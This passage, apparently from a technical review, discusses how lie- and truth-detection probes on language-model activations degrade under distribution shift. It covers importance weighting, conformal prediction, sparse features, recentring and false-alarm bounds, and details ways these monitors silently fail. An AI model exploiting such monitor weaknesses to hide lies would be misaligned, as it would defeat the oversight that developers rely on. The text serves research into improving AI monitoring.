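Real chats come close to this case. The example in the theory section used activations with 4,096 independent numbers, each shifted by a tenth of its standard deviation. If the numbers are normally distributed, the average squared weight is e^(4,096 × 0.01), or about 6 × 10¹⁷. The developer would need about that many templates to match one example from deployment. With only 100 numbers, 1,000 templates would be equivalent to about 370 examples from deployment. The numbers in real activations are not independent, but the difference between a template and a long conversation is also much larger than the shift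 in this example.

Software will return weights even when a classifier separates templates from chats perfectly, and the effective sample size may not reveal the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues restricted one classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 because it sometimes returned exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. With those limits, a classifier that separates templates from chats perfectly gives every template a probability of 0.01 and a weight of about 0.01. Equal weights leave the probe unchanged, and the effective sample size is still the full 1,000.

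The average weight over the training data is a better check. It is 1 when overlap is full and the weights are correct. It would be 0.01 in the perfect-separation case and 0.5 in the case with no negated sentences, where the training data cover only half of deployment.

### When weights stop mattering

Shimodaira showed that weighting is unnecessary if the family of probes contains the true relation between activations and labels, and this also holds for very flexible models. Gogolashvili and colleagues showed that a model fitted with any set of weights converges to the best approximation under those weights. If the family contains the true relation, that approximation is the same for all weights. Otherwise, importance weights lead to the best approximation for deployment. Flexible models usually come closer to the true relation, which leaves less error for the weights to correct.

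Weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the class with more weight more often. After 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weightings had no distinguishable effect. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, and in logistic regression on points that a straight line could separate.

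The logistic loss shows why. If a probe classifies an example correctly by a large margin *m*, its loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying this by a weight *r* gives

r · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log r)).

A weight of 10 therefore acts as if the margin were 2.3 smaller. When a probe can classify every training example correctly, training keeps increasing its coefficients to reduce the loss further. The margins then grow without limit, so a fixed difference of 2.3 stops mattering.

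In the negation example, unweighted logistic regression starts in the direction (1, 2.7), like the difference of means. As training continues, the coefficient on association settles at (log 19)/6, or about 0.49, because affirmative sentences outnumber negated ones by 19 to 1. The coefficient on truth keeps growing, and once it passes 1.47, the probe classifies the negated sentences correctly.

A penalty on large coefficients limits this growth and restores some of the weighting's effect. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about this remedy because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting that developers choose for other reasons. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect fades, in terms of margins and how gradient descent approaches a solution.

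The experiments above reweighted whole classes, which corresponds to label shift. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found the same fading after about 230 passes and then tested covariate shift. The task was to separate animals from vehicles after the ratio of cats to dogs, or of cars to trucks, had changed. Weighting did not help, but this is weak evidence against it because even a model trained without any shift was only about 50% accurate.

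Truth probes can usually separate their training examples perfectly, and in that case the effect of importance weights on logistic regression fades as training continues. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can almost always separate up to 4,097 examples, whatever their labels, and Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 1,600 statements. With logistic regression, the importance weights would therefore act mainly through the regularization penalty and the number of training steps. Importance weights always affect a difference-of-means probe, so it is probably the better type to weight.

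### Weighting in a smaller space

Much of the difference between templates and chats has nothing to do with truth, but it still makes the weights more extreme. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, try to remove this irrelevant part in three stages:

1. Use labelled training data to learn a compressed version of each input that keeps the information about the label.
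2. Train a classifier on the compressed inputs to estimate the ratio between deployment and training.
3. Fit the final predictor on the compressed training inputs with those weights.

The weight of a compressed input is the average of the original weights of all the inputs that compress to it, so variation unrelated to the label averages out. In one of the paper's models, the label depends on a single number. Each irrelevant number that shifts by an amount τ, between −1 and 1, multiplies the main error term of ordinary weighting by 1 + τ²/3. One shift of 0.5 increases the error term by 8%, but 100 such shifts increase it about 3,000-fold. Weighting in the compressed space avoids this increase.

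The theory requires three conditions. The compressed input must keep all the information the full input contains about the label, in both training and deployment. The relation between the compressed input and the label must be the same in both. And the ratio between the original distributions must lie between two fixed positive limits, which is a strong form of overlap.

The last condition almost certainly fails for templates and real chats, since some activations occur only in one or the other. When it fails, a compression that keeps all the information in the templates may lose some in chats. The probe's score in the two-feature example is such a compression, since it is sufficient for affirmative sentences but not for a mixture that includes negated ones. The conditions are more plausible for two sets of chats, such as labelled conversations from last month and unlabelled ones from this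 month.

Jiao and colleagues tested the method on images and tables, and it had the highest average accuracy of four variants on all six datasets. They also compared it with ten other methods on photographs of objects from four sources. In one comparison, they started from a network already trained on a large image collection, which is more like building a probe on a language model's activations. This raised the method's accuracy, but it raised the other methods' accuracy more, and the method did worse than all ten on three of the four target sources. On one source, ordinary training with no correction, which was one of the ten, reached 95.8%, while the new method reached 85.9%.

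### Weighted conformal prediction

A developer who can't repair a probe may still want to know which of its verdicts to trust. The weighted conformal prediction method of Tibshirani and colleagues gives each statement a set of possible labels: "true", "false" or both. If covariate shift and overlap hold and the weights are correct, the set contains the right label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, however poor the probe is. For a truth probe, it would work like this:

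1. Take labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one, record the probability that the probe gave to the wrong label.
2. Give each example a share of the total weight equal to r(xᵢ) / [Σ r(xⱼ) + r(x)], where *x* is the new statement. Assign the remaining share, r(x) / [Σ r(xⱼ) + r(x)], to a score of infinity.
3. Find the lowest threshold that puts at least 90% of the weight at or below it.
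4. Keep a label for the new statement if the probability that the probe gives to the opposite label is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the probability that the probe gives the wrong label is below 0.2 for all 950 affirmative examples but spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 for the 50 negated ones. Without weights, the threshold falls below 0.2, and the sets contain the right label for about 95% of affirmative sentences and no negated ones. If half the sentences in deployment are negated, that is about 47% of the total. With weights, the threshold rises to about 0.96, and the sets contain the right label for all affirmative sentences and about 80% of negated ones.

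This meets the target of including the right label in 90% of sets on average, but not for negated sentences alone. It also makes many sets uninformative, because a set contains both labels unless the probe gives one of them a probability below 4%. Sets with both labels still count toward the target because they always include the right one.

In the earlier case of perfect separation, the templates have a total weight of about 10 and a new chat has a weight of 99. The chat's own share is about 91%, so the threshold is infinite and every chat gets both labels. This is the right result, because the templates provide no reliable information about chats, but it leaves the developer without a working monitor.

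Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and prediction sets meant to contain the right value 90% of the time. After a shift, the unweighted sets contained it 82.2% of the time. True weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights estimated with a classifier raised it to 91.0%. An activation has thousands of numbers, not five, so this does not show that estimated weights would be good enough for a truth probe. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a later textbook, also covers a version for label shift and results for shifts of limited size.

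### Evidence from truth probes

Published tests of importance weighting on truth probes are hard to find and may not exist. Weighting cannot fix one case in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, because no set of weights on the ally trials can separate the true bit from the prescribed answer.

Weighting might help if the training set contained a small number of rival trials. Researchers could easily test this by fitting probes with and without weights on city sentences, 5% of them negated, and testing the probes on an even mixture of negated and unnegated sentences. A third probe trained on an even mixture would show how much of the possible improvement weighting achieves.

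Jayabahu's results also show that refitting a probe on new labelled data can make it worse if the data are too narrow. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 14 new wordings of the system prompt. A probe carried over from a reference wording had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted on the ally trials of each new wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000. A developer who refits a working probe only on straightforward chats, in which the truth and the expected answer coincide, could make it worse in the same way.

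Truth probes have improved most clearly when researchers changed the labelled data, either by training on many kinds of truth together or by balancing the labels to keep probes from relying on shortcuts. Researchers have also tried changing the activations.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe that uses them might avoid accidental patterns in its training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared such probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B.

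For eight of the tasks, the probes were trained on normal data and tested on shifted examples. The shifts included translating the text, changing people's names, and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the full activation did better overall than the sparse-feature probes. None of the eight tasks involved judging whether a statement is true; they included judging grammar and recognising whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room".

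The team then asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of three tasks, and the team concluded that the third needed all eight. Yoo and Skapars got larger gains with deception probes by using descriptions to choose components, so human-readable descriptions may still be useful even if sparse autoencoders are not the best source of them.

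*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) proposes another set of coordinates, based on the hypothesis that a model's behaviour carries over between settings through the persona it adopts.

### Further training on the new text

Another approach is to make the new text more familiar to the model whose activations the probe uses. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues ran stories through a separate model to detect whether the final sentence contradicted the rest, as when a character who has been bald for years goes for a haircut. They trained that model further on 1,000 stories with correct endings, then refitted a linear probe on the original labelled data.

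| Reading model | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.14 (from 0.75 to 0.89) |

The further training needed no examples of contradictions, which would be an advantage for real traffic. But the final probe was trained on labelled stories of the same kind as the test stories, so the experiment does not show that an old probe would transfer better. The benchmark has only 2,000 examples, and if the 1,000 correct stories included some test stories, the reading model may have recognised them.

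The signal may also reflect things other than contradiction. When O'Neill and colleagues ran one of their probes on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages with the lowest scores consistently contained repetition. A user's chat that repeats earlier phrases could therefore get a low score even if it contains no contradiction.

This approach has a further drawback for lie detection. A separate reading model can judge whether a reply fits its context, but the reading model's activations do not show what the model that wrote the reply believed. Training the deployed model itself would change the product and might require a new probe.

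### Recentring and new thresholds

If a chat format shifts every score by the same amount, a developer can fix the problem without changing the probe's direction. Recentring replaces the training average *μ* with the average of recent deployment activations:

score = *w* · (*h* − *μ*(deployment)).

If a format adds a constant vector *c* to every activation, the average activation also shifts by *c*, so subtracting the average removes it. This doesn't change the ranking within one format, but it can raise the AUROC across several formats if the developer recentres each one separately, as Ichmoukhamedov and Martens did. To do this in a monitor, the developer would first need to collect a batch of similar conversations to compute the average.

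Recentring assumes that the share of true statements hasn't changed. Suppose true statements score 5 on average and false ones −5, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the monitor flags scores below 0. If half the training statements were true, the average score was 0. If 95% of deployed statements are true, the average is 4.5, and recentring lowers the average score of true statements to 0.5. The monitor would then flag about 40% of true statements, even though the threshold worked well before recentring.

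A new threshold avoids this assumption if the developer has labels from deployment, as Azaria and Mitchell had for their generated sentences. For rare behaviour such as lying, a developer can also control false alarms without any labels. If a share π of answers are lies, and the monitor flags a share *q* of all answers, then

false positive rate ≤ q / (1 − π).

The bound holds because the flagged honest answers can't outnumber all the flagged answers. If 1% of answers are lies and the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of recent scores, the false positive rate is at most 1.01%. Updating the threshold this way could prevent a jump in false alarms like the one Shire and Kim found after a model update, but it doesn't control how many lies the monitor catches. If the probe's scores no longer differed between lies and honest answers, the monitor would still flag 1% of answers and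 would catch about 1% of the lies.
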